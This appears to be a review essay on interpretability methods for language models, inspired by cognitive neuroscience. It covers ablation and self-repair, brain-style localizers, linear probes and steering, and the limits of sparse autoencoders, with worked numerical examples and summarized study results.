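*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to turn lessons from neuroscience into rules for AI research. It adapted David Marr and Tomaso Poggio's 1976 scheme, which separates what a system computes from how it does so. To explain how a model recalls that Paris is the capital of France, researchers would define the task, propose a sequence of steps, identify the basic operations those steps require, and find the parts of the network that perform them. Findings at each of these levels would narrow the possibilities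 at the others.

Vilas and colleagues concluded that neuroscientists had overstated the benefits of starting from either theories or data, and that researchers need to do both at once. They also recommended "severe tests," which a wrong explanation would probably fail. For example, a method fails such a test if it finds the same mechanism in a trained network and an untrained one.

Hu and colleagues cite this framework but argue that researchers still lack a general logic for moving from interpretability results to claims about mechanisms. They begin with a warning that every conclusion depends partly on how researchers made the measurement, and then set out five principles:

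1. Treat the choice of what to study as a hypothesis. A single unit, a feature or a whole population of units might turn out to be the right level of explanation. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read information about a task from a population of neurons after excluding the individually selective ones.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses. Researchers can read the category of an object from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorize it.
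3. Distinguish having an effect from having a particular role. If removing a part harms performance, researchers still need to find out what the part does.
4. Work out how the parts depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced a movement-planning area on one side of a mouse's brain, its activity pattern quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the mouse had to respond, which suggested that each side can restore the other.
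5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and models, and use the answer to reconsider the original choice of what to study.

Hu and colleagues do not expect every study to address all five principles or to take them in order. Their paper argues for the principles but doesn't test whether researchers who follow them reach better conclusions. Still, researchers can use the principles to identify specific gaps in existing work. A successful linear probe, for instance, doesn't satisfy the second principle, and Jonas and Kording's experiment with disabled transistors shows what can happen when researchers ignore the third.

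### Why removing a part can mislead

For the third principle, Hu and colleagues use an example from songbirds. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied Nif, a brain area that sends signals to HVC, an area that zebra finches need for their songs. When they temporarily silenced Nif with a drug, adult birds produced variable, unstructured sounds like those of young birds learning to sing. When they destroyed Nif instead, the birds resumed singing two days later, and their songs were almost normal from the start.

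The first result suggests that Nif is essential for singing, but the second suggests that it isn't. To explain the difference, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC in four birds before and after destroying Nif on one side. HVC's activity dropped sharply, then recovered along with the song over the following hours and days. HVC could evidently produce the song without Nif, but not immediately after suddenly losing Nif's input. Temporarily silencing Nif had therefore exaggerated its role.

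Removing a part can also make it look less important than it is. *Methods matter*, a review of such techniques in animals, describes two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanently destroying either one causes only a temporary impairment, but destroying both causes a lasting one. An experimenter who destroyed only one at a time might conclude that neither was important.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar in language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, they removed the output of one attention layer, which carries information between tokens, and another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so might encourage backups.

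In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured the effect for individual attention heads, the parts that make up such a layer. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the model's score for the correct next token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, changes elsewhere have made up the other 0.3. They found this compensation in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the score rose after they removed a helpful head. Perhaps 30 percent of the compensation came from a final step that rescales the activations.

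*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the other parts are not reacting to damage, and that some parts, which it calls counterweights, already oppose the main signal in the intact model. Suppose a main part adds 5 to the score for an answer and a counterweight responds by subtracting 2, for a total of 3. If a researcher removes the main part's signal, the counterweight has nothing to oppose and subtracts nothing, so the total falls from 3 to 0. A researcher who expected a drop of 5 would see a drop of 3 and think that the model had repaired 2 points of damage.

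To test this, Ahmad and colleagues gradually changed the signal instead of simply deleting it. They gave four language models true and false statements and located one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right answer. They then measured how the contribution E of each later part varied with the strength of the signal, λ:

E(λ) = own + γλ

λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal carries no information about the answer, and −1 when the signal indicates the opposite answer. "Own" is the part's contribution at λ = 0, and γ is negative for a counterweight. In the invented example, "own" is 0 and γ is −2.

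E changed steadily. If parts switched on only after serious damage, it would have stayed flat and then jumped. Of the 81 later parts tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. This is good evidence against emergency repair in this task, but the task was a single true-or-false judgment, and Ahmad and colleagues chose parts associated with words about truth. Rushing and Nanda studied ordinary text, where compensation may have several causes.

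The same analysis shows a problem with setting a part's activation to zero, the most common way to remove it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 4 for the matching false one, so the neutral value is 5. The false statement puts the neuron 1 below neutral, but setting it to zero puts it 5 below. Zeroing is mathematically exact, but instead of simply removing the information, it sends a "false" signal five times as strong as the normal one. Replacing the activation with its average would be neutral in this example, though Ahmad and colleagues found that averages can also miss the neutral point for individual pairs of statements.

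The parallel with songbirds is only partial, because HVC adjusted over hours and days, while a language model's connections stay fixed during an ablation. Any compensation therefore happens within a single computation, with no later recovery. Ablating part of a model is more like silencing Nif for a few minutes than destroying it. AI researchers also have the advantage of being able to undo an ablation and repeat it at many strengths, or remove two suspected backups together, on exactly the same inputs.

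## What have localizers and probes established about language models?

Several groups have used localizers designed for brain imaging to select units in language models, then ablated those units to test whether the models depended on them.

### Units that respond to language

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 language models with the contrast used to find language regions in people. Each model read 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 nonwords. For each unit, the researchers calculated a t-value, which is the difference between its average responses to sentences and to nonwords, divided by the standard error of that difference. They then ranked the units by t-value and kept the highest. A model with 32 layers of 4,096 units has 131,072 units, so its top 1 percent contains 1,310.

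The team then ablated the selected units in ten models. Ablating the top 0.125 percent, or about 160 units in a model of that size, lowered scores on language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. With the top 1 percent ablated, none of the five example models could continue "The quick brown fox." Mistral 7B mostly repeated the word "fool." With random units ablated instead, four of the five finished the sentence correctly, and the other wrote "lamb" instead of "dog."

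The selected units also behaved like the brain's language regions on new material. They responded most to sentences, less to scrambled words or grammatical nonsense, and least to scrambled nonwords. They also responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to sentences.

However, people with damage to their language regions can often still reason and do arithmetic, whereas models without their language units could not understand any task given in words. The units are evidently necessary for reading, but the ablations do not show that they serve only language. Random units are also a weak comparison, because some neurons are highly active on every kind of input and removing them harms everything the model does. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) excludes the most active 0.1 percent of neurons from its analysis for this reason.

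A narrower contrast gives a more specific test. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) compared grammatical sentences with nearly identical ungrammatical ones for 67 rules of English, using 1,000 pairs per rule. The researchers split each rule's pairs in half and used the localizer to select units from each half separately. Averaged over seven models, the two selections shared between 63 and 95 percent of their units, depending on the rule. When the researchers used only grammatical sentences and randomly labeled half of them "ungrammatical", the overlap was about 1 percent.

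Ablating the selected units lowered accuracy on held-out pairs by an average of 7.6 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for random units. But the average drop was 20.9 percent in Gemma and only 0.8 percent in DeepSeek. The rules with the most consistent units were not the ones where ablation lowered accuracy the most. A localizer can therefore select nearly the same units every time even when ablating them has little effect on accuracy.

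### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Its standard brain localizer contrasts ten stories about a person who holds a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. Both kinds of story describe something that is no longer true, but only the first requires thinking about a mind. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used these stories on ten language models, they found specialized units in only four. A localizer for general reasoning, which contrasts hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, found them in only three.

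A larger attempt that included two of the same researchers was less successful. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models and five models that also process images. Ablating the top-ranked 1 percent of units did not do significantly more harm than ablating random units. On one set of mathematics problems, ablating the lowest-ranked units did the most harm. On all three theory-of-mind tests, ablating the arithmetic units did more harm than ablating the theory-of-mind units.

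Part of the problem may be the small number of stories. A ranking always produces a top 1 percent, even if no unit distinguishes the two kinds of story. With ten stories of each kind, about 1,310 of 131,072 units would have t-values above 2.55 by chance. The lowest-ranked units may also be a poor control, because a unit with a very negative t-value responds strongly to the comparison stories.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, addressed both problems. They had GPT-5 write 100 new stories for each of 14 conditions, modeled on materials from earlier brain studies. They kept only units with a statistically significant contrast, up to 1 percent of the model. As controls, they ablated equal numbers of units whose t-values were closest to zero. Some of their contrasts were also better matched. In one, the model reads the same story about two people dividing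 money and answers a question about either what one of them believes or how much money that person ends up with.

Their main question was whether the same units also serve pragmatics, which is understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony or hints. They had already found that models with higher theory-of-mind scores tended to have higher pragmatics scores (a correlation of 0.68 across 48 models), but this could simply mean that some models are better at everything. They therefore tested six predictions by ablating units in 20 models. These are the results averaged over models and over eight versions of the localizer:

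| Prediction | Estimate (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation lowers theory-of-mind scores | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | Supported |
| It lowers them more than ablating control units does | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | Supported |
| Ablation lowers pragmatics scores | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | Supported |
| It lowers them more than ablating control units does | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | Supported |
| Ablation does not lower scores on basic language tests | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) | No clear drop |
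| Ablation lowers pragmatics scores more than basic language scores | 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.41) | Not supported |

This type of analysis normally measures effects in log odds. For a model that is right 70 percent of the time, an effect of 0.25 would lower accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points, and 0.06 by just over 1. The estimates imply that ablating control units did about three quarters as much damage as ablating the theory-of-mind units. A unit that responds equally to both kinds of story may still be important to the model's performance. The interval for basic language also includes a drop as large as the one in theory of mind.

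Only the localizers built from false-belief stories and money games found units whose ablation clearly did more harm than the controls. The localizer about irony and deception did not, although it seems closest to pragmatics. Ablating the successful localizers' units also hurt the models' ability to track which object is in which box, about as much as it hurt theory of mind. Following a story about a false belief requires remembering where things are, so the units may partly track locations instead of representing minds. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence for shared units "suggestive," which seems right.

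### Choosing units by their effects

A localizer selects units that respond to a task, but researchers usually want the ones that affect the answer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, selected neurons by their estimated effects instead. They used 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem had a nearly identical twin with a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated the effect of replacing a neuron's activation on one problem with its activation on the twin:

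estimated effect = (a_twin − a_original) × g

Here g is how much the model's preference for the original answer changes per unit of activation. If a neuron's activation is 2 on the original problem and 5 on its twin, and g is −0.1, the swap should lower that preference by 0.3. This approximation lets researchers score every neuron at once instead of ablating them one by one.

Han and colleagues took the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task, replaced their activations with those from the twin problems, and measured performance on all the other tasks. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percent on tasks in the same domain and 2.5 percent on tasks in other domains. The separation was weaker for social reasoning, where the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 percent. When the team clustered the tasks by how many neurons they shared, without using the domain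 labels, the clusters closely matched the four original domains.

Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, which could explain some of the overlap. Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, an old model that represents the meanings of words but fails the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, the analysis separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. This comparison isn't decisive, because a model that can't solve a problem may have no neurons that reliably push it toward the answer. But the team also controlled for similarity in meaning between prompts, and the overlap still carried information about the domain.

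This is the best evidence so far that language models have specialized parts for different kinds of reasoning. It suggests that the earlier localizers had trouble partly because they selected units by their responses. Model size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because Jamaa and colleagues tested models with up to 90 billion parameters.

### Two ways to get a direction

A localizer scores units one at a time, while a linear probe weighs them together. One common kind of probe estimates the probability p that a concept is present:

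p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the probe's direction (one weight per unit), w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to bring p close to 1 for examples with the concept and close to 0 for the rest.

Researchers can also get a direction without training anything, by subtracting averages:

d = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it)

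The contrast and the probe can give different directions. Suppose a concept adds 1 to unit 1, and something unrelated, such as the length of the text, adds a varying amount n to both unit 1 and unit 2. The activations are then (1 + n, n) with the concept and (n, n) without it. If n has the same average in both cases, the contrast gives the direction (1, 0), which correctly shows that only unit 1 responds to the concept. A probe detects the concept better with the direction (1, −1), because subtracting unit 2 cancels n. But a researcher who took the probe's weights as a map of where the model represents the concept would wrongly conclude that unit 2 represents it too.

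Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, built contrast directions for 24 concepts, including Paris. They averaged a model's activations over a few sentences about Paris, some of which described the city without naming it, and subtracted the average for ten neutral sentences. They then added this direction to the model's activations as it processed an unrelated prompt, a technique called steering:

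h′ = h + c‖h‖ × d/‖d‖

Here ‖h‖ is the overall size of the activations, so the added amount is always the same fraction c of that size. The researchers measured how much more likely words such as "Paris," "France" and "Eiffel" became relative to words about Tokyo. A concept passed if adding its direction made its own words relatively more likely, adding the paired concept's direction did the reverse, and adding random directions did neither. They chose the layer and steering strength using some concepts and tested those choices on others.

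In five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 71 and 100 percent of the concepts passed. In a less careful version of the analysis, steering seemed to work better in larger models, but this trend disappeared when the researchers corrected their measurement. The directions may still represent words more than ideas, because some of the sentences used to build the Paris direction contain the word "Paris," which also counts toward the score. Wu and colleagues recommend repeating the test without the names.

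### What does a successful probe prove?

A probe that works on new examples shows that the activations contain information about a concept. Researchers need further controls to conclude anything more.

Researchers use random labels to check how much of a probe's success comes from its own capacity to fit data. A probe with 4,096 weights can separate 200 training examples under almost any labeling, so its training accuracy means little. Wu and colleagues trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of 45 cities from activations on the cities' names. In all 17 models tested, the probes explained roughly 43 to 68 percent of the variation among held-out cities, and close to none when the researchers shuffled the coordinates. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a harder control, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same in every sentence. A probe can succeed at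 this by memorizing words, even on new sentences, so to be convincing it needs to do much better on the real concept than on the random labels.

A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the concept. In a pilot experiment, Armstrong and colleagues found that activations at the end of multiple-choice questions grouped by the letter the model was about to answer, not by the subject of the question, so they removed the answer choices from the prompts. The general remedy is to test the probe on data from a different source, where the accompanying feature is less likely to predict the concept.

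In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when a model is giving false answers. They trained the probes on trivia, biomedical questions and web searches, then tested each one on the other two sets. All six combinations did better than chance. But they used only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none, so the probes might detect unfamiliar questions rather than false answers, and they might do worse on questions that the model sometimes gets right.

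Even a probe that passes both tests can find information that the model doesn't use. Hu and colleagues cite studies showing that models can encode properties of language that their task doesn't require, and that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the information matters. To test for use, researchers have to change the information and see whether the model's behavior changes. They can remove a probe's direction by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it:

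h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

Afterward w·h′ is 0, so this probe can no longer distinguish the examples. Other directions may carry the same information, so researchers often train a new probe and repeat the step until no probe succeeds.

Steering instead tests whether later layers respond to a direction. If adding the Paris direction makes a model write about the Eiffel Tower, then they do, but this doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction to recall facts about Paris.

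Armstrong and colleagues found that a probe can detect a distinction even when a model has no separate neurons for it. In three models, a probe identified which of four academic subjects a question belonged to with over 85 percent accuracy. But none of the models' 939,008 neurons had more than 60 percent of its activity on one subject, where an even split would be 25 percent. Ablating the neurons most selective for a subject harmed performance on that subject at most 2.4 times as much as on the others. For English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, the ratio ranged from 37 to more than 500. The models may still use information about academic subjects, but a researcher couldn't remove it by ablating a separate group of neurons.

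### Do the objections from 2006 apply?

Friston and colleagues warned that a region's selectivity may depend on the task used to find it. In language models, selectivity can depend on both the task and how researchers rank the units. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons specific to Chinese and to English. When they ranked neurons by estimated effect, ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but the English neurons were clearly specific in only five. When they ranked by activation instead, each language's neurons were specific in seven of the nine models they tested.

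Even what counts as a "language unit" depends on the contrast used to find it. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with nonwords, which selects whatever a model needs to read at all, and the units they found were necessary for every task given in words. Han and colleagues compared sentences such as "the key is" and "the keys are," which isolates grammar, and ablating the language neurons they found lowered performance in other domains by less than 0.5 percent. The two groups also ablated in different ways, so the contrast may not explain all of the difference.

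The critics also complained that localizers draw attention away from everything outside the selected region. Cavus and colleagues found an example when they re-examined "hallucination neurons," a small set of neurons that earlier researchers had linked to false answers. The probe that selects them has a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which makes it use few neurons. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on them. The penalty is 1 whether all the weight is on one neuron or split evenly (0.5 + 0.5), so small chance differences in the data determine which neurons the probe keeps.

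In three analyses of Gemma 3, the probe selected 22 neurons, 19 of which correlated at above 0.7 with neurons it had left out. A penalty on squared weights favors dividing the weight evenly between two correlated neurons, since 0.5² + 0.5² is 0.5, while putting all the weight on one gives 1. Under that penalty, at most a quarter of the original neurons remained among the top-ranked ones, so the probe's list of neurons was partly arbitrary even though its success was real.

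Estimates of causal importance can be just as arbitrary for single neurons. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.06 between two rankings of neurons by their importance for reasoning, each based on half of the data. For groups of about 100 neurons, the correlation was 0.78. Han and colleagues removed larger groups, so this doesn't undermine their ablations, but it is a reason not to attach much meaning to any one neuron in such a ranking.

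The complaint about names may be the most serious. Armstrong and colleagues found that ablating "code" neurons lowered scores on English-language mathematics problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than ablating random neurons did. Ablating "English" neurons usually had a smaller effect. When Cavus and colleagues suppressed "hallucination neurons," accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, although the name suggests it would rise.

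Researchers can test whether a named category fits a language model by checking whether the model uses the same units for everything in the category. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that agreement rules, such as matching a verb to its subject or "these" to a plural noun, shared many units. Linguists also group rules about quantifiers together, but each of these rules had its own consistent units and shared few with the others.

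## Do sparse autoencoders find parts that a model uses?

Researchers don't have to choose categories such as "quantifiers" before training a sparse autoencoder, so it might reveal distinctions that a model makes and linguists do not. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a more ambitious hope, that if researchers could list every feature in a model, they might be able to check that it will never lie. This would require that the model have one correct list of features and that an autoencoder find it.

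### The encoder, the decoder and the objective

Let x be a model's activations for one token, a list of n numbers. The encoder turns x into z, a list of m feature activations, where m is usually many times larger than n:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc holds one row of weights for each feature, b_enc holds one constant for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x:

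x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and b_dec is a constant list. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over many tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Every direction must have length 1. Otherwise, training could double a direction's length and halve its activation, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

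In the earlier example, two units represent three concepts, with the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the encoder uses these numbers as its weights, each constant in b_enc is −0.1, b_dec is zero, and λ is 0.2. For x = (2, 0), the weighted sums are 2, −1 and −1. Adding the constants gives 1.9, −1.1 and −1.1, and ReLU leaves 1.9, 0 and 0. The table compares this result with two other ways to describe the same activations.

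| Activations of A, B, C | Reconstruction | Error | Penalty | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9, 0, 0 | (1.9, 0) | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3, 1, 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last description is exact, but it uses three features and has by far the highest penalty. The penalty also shrinks every activation, so 1.9 scores better than the correct value of 2. Newer designs try to avoid this shrinkage. TopK keeps only the k largest activations for each token, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets anything below it to zero.

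### What the constraint favors

In the notation used for brain responses, X ≈ RW, each token's z is a row of R, and the decoder directions are the rows of W. Using a sparse autoencoder means assuming that each input activates few features, which is an assumption about R, whereas Norman-Haignere and colleagues made an assumption about W, the weights across voxels. Non-negative factorization allows no negative numbers in R or W, while a sparse autoencoder excludes them only from R.

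The sparsity assumption has roots in neuroscience. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work in the 1990s by Olshausen and Field, who showed that a sparse code could explain which visual patterns simple cells in the visual cortex respond to.

Sparsity can favor the wrong features even when the reconstruction is perfect. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes separately. Suppose these six directions are perpendicular and have length 1. An autoencoder with six features describes a blue square as 1 × blue + 1 × square, for a penalty of 2λ. An autoencoder with nine features can have one for every combination. Its "blue square" feature needs an activation of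 √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The larger autoencoder therefore learns the nine combinations, although the network uses six parts.

Something similar seems to happen in real models. Leask and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on the decoder directions of a larger one, which had 49,152 features and was trained on GPT-2. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the parts explained only 55 percent of the variation in the directions, which means many features were not simply combinations of them.

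A smaller autoencoder leaves things out, so it does not solve the problem. Leask and colleagues moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Some features only repeated what the smaller autoencoder already represented, but others added information. For example, an autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", which an autoencoder with 768 features lacked. They conclude that no single size gives a complete list of indivisible features and recommend choosing a size to suit the task.

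The concepts a sparse autoencoder can find also depend on its rule for deciding which features are active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each design works best if the model arranges its concepts in a particular way. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a straight boundary. Suppose three concepts set the same unit to 0, 1 and 3. A ReLU feature based on this unit can isolate the concept at 0 or the one at 3, but not the one at 1, because any feature active at 1 is also active at 0 or 3. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. This allows more flexible boundaries, but a simple input gets as many features as a complex one.

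In a test with artificial two-dimensional data, Hindupur and colleagues scored how well single features detected each concept, with 1 meaning no misses and no false alarms. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders scored 1 for a concept that a straight line could separate from the others, but at most 0.5 for a concept that no straight line could separate. In another test, five concepts varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK autoencoder, which uses only the k most active features for each input, explained 80 percent of the variation within a concept only when k exceeded the concept's number of dimensions.

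They also built a new design, SpaDE, whose features respond to how close the activations are to a learned point. It detected both concepts perfectly in the first test. It also had features that perfectly detected the parts of speech in a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, and a few classes, such as French horns and gas pumps, in an image network. But SpaDE makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and the tests used only concepts that exclude one another. The choice of design therefore partly determines which concepts researchers discover, just as the choice between independent components and non-negative factors partly determines what they find in cortex.

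### Known answers and random parts

Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so researchers can't check whether an autoencoder has found them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features, and made each activation by adding together about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four autoencoder designs, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number to use per activation.

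They counted a true feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity with it above 0.8, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, so the task was possible. The other three designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), although they explained about 67 percent of the variation in the activations.

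When some features were far more common than others, as they seem to be in language models, every design explained about 71 percent of the variation. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common. Rare features contribute little to the average error, so training to reduce that error does little to recover them. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right parts.

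The next experiment used real activations from the middle of Gemma 2, with 73,728 features per autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues compared normal training with three restricted versions. One had random decoder directions that training could not change. Another let each direction move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting point. The third had random encoder weights, so that chance largely determined which passages would activate a feature. These are the averages of three runs with BatchTopK:

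| Version | Variation explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The concept test covers subjects such as sentiment, professions and programming languages, and guessing would score 0.5. In the editing test, researchers replace some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo." A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. An algorithm learns which features to replace, and even a random dictionary gives it thousands to choose from.

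The features in the restricted versions were also easy to describe. Descriptions written by GPT-4o-mini were 90 percent accurate in predicting whether a passage would activate a feature of the fully trained autoencoder, and 88 percent accurate for the one whose directions stayed near their random starting values. One well-described feature from the restricted versions responded to words expressing kindness.

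Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines "match" full training, which is somewhat too strong. Full training explained significantly more variation in all 30 comparisons across models, layers and designs. It was also significantly better at detecting concepts in 21 of them and at editing facts in 20, even with only three runs of each version. In a later layer of Gemma, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.81 for detecting concepts, while the best restricted version scored 0.76.

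The restricted versions also learned more than you would expect from their names. With random directions, the encoder could still learn when to activate each feature. A direction that must keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be the sum of 0.8 times that starting point and 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random starting point is almost at right angles to any given concept's direction, so training could move a feature to a similarity of about 0.6 with a real concept's direction. The results still show that these scores aren't enough to establish that an autoencoder has found a model's features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a rejection of autoencoders themselves.

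Counting the features that affect a model's output is not a sufficient check either. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counted 328 features in a trained autoencoder whose estimated effect exceeded a fixed threshold. With a random decoder, 225 features still passed. With a random encoder, 3,040 passed, because nearly every feature was active all the time and each one changed the output a little.

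### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues asked what an autoencoder finds in a network with no knowledge of language. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained autoencoders on the original and randomized models, had a language model describe a sample of the features, and tested how well the descriptions predicted which tokens activated each feature.

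In the larger models, the scores for trained and randomized networks were very similar. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random list of numbers for each token, so that the same word had a different representation each time it appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance. A random network preserves much of the structure of its input text. If a word always produces similar activations, an autoencoder can find a feature for that word even if the network has learned nothing about it.

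One difference was that, in trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as features for abstract concepts would. In randomized networks, even late-layer features mostly responded to one token or a few. Autoencoders evidently do pick up things that a model has learned, but we can't tell from a high average description score how many of the features reflect learning.

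### Do the same features come back?

Vul and colleagues trusted a group of voxels only if its profile recurred across people. A similar test for an autoencoder is to train it again on the same data from different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose matched the features from two such runs and counted a pair as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a similarity of at least 0.7. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of them. On a much smaller Pythia model, two runs shared 42 percent. Across nine runs on that model, about 35 percent of a typical run's features appeared in no other run. Some of these unshared features had good descriptions, so a single run can miss features that people would find meaningful.

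Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. They compared only decoder directions, a less demanding test, and found that a feature had on average a 75 percent chance of reappearing in another run. They called a feature stable if it appeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs and unstable if it appeared in at most 5 percent. The proportions depended on the design:

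| Design | Average active features | Variation explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The unstable features were mostly rare and concerned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2, and measured how well the model predicted the next token. They removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for their rarity, but removing the stable ones still worsened the predictions much more.

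Many unstable features may be different descriptions of the same thing. For example, language models can represent the days of the week as points around a circle in a plane. Suppose one run covers that plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest directions from the two runs are 60 degrees apart, for a similarity of 0.5, so none of them match. But both sets span the same plane. The choice of directions within it is as arbitrary as the choice among factorizations that fit a table of brain responses equally well.

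Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea with artificial data in which 80 features had unrelated directions and 20 shared a plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every training run, while the 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main dimensions of the unstable features from one run described the unstable features from another run almost as well as the second run's own main dimensions did. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because the unstable features spread over about 60 percent of the available dimensions. But the finding suggests that researchers should sometimes study a group of related features instead of interpreting each one.

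Stability can also distinguish a trained model from a randomized one, which descriptions failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomized GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, although many of the rest still had convincing descriptions. They call this a dead-salmon control, after a demonstration in which a dead salmon in a brain scanner seemed to respond to photographs until researchers corrected for the number of tests.

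A stable feature can still be the wrong one. If sparsity favors one feature for "blue square" over separate features for "blue" and "square," every run may return the same combined feature. JumpReLU was more stable than TopK on GPT-2, but it recovered far fewer of the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

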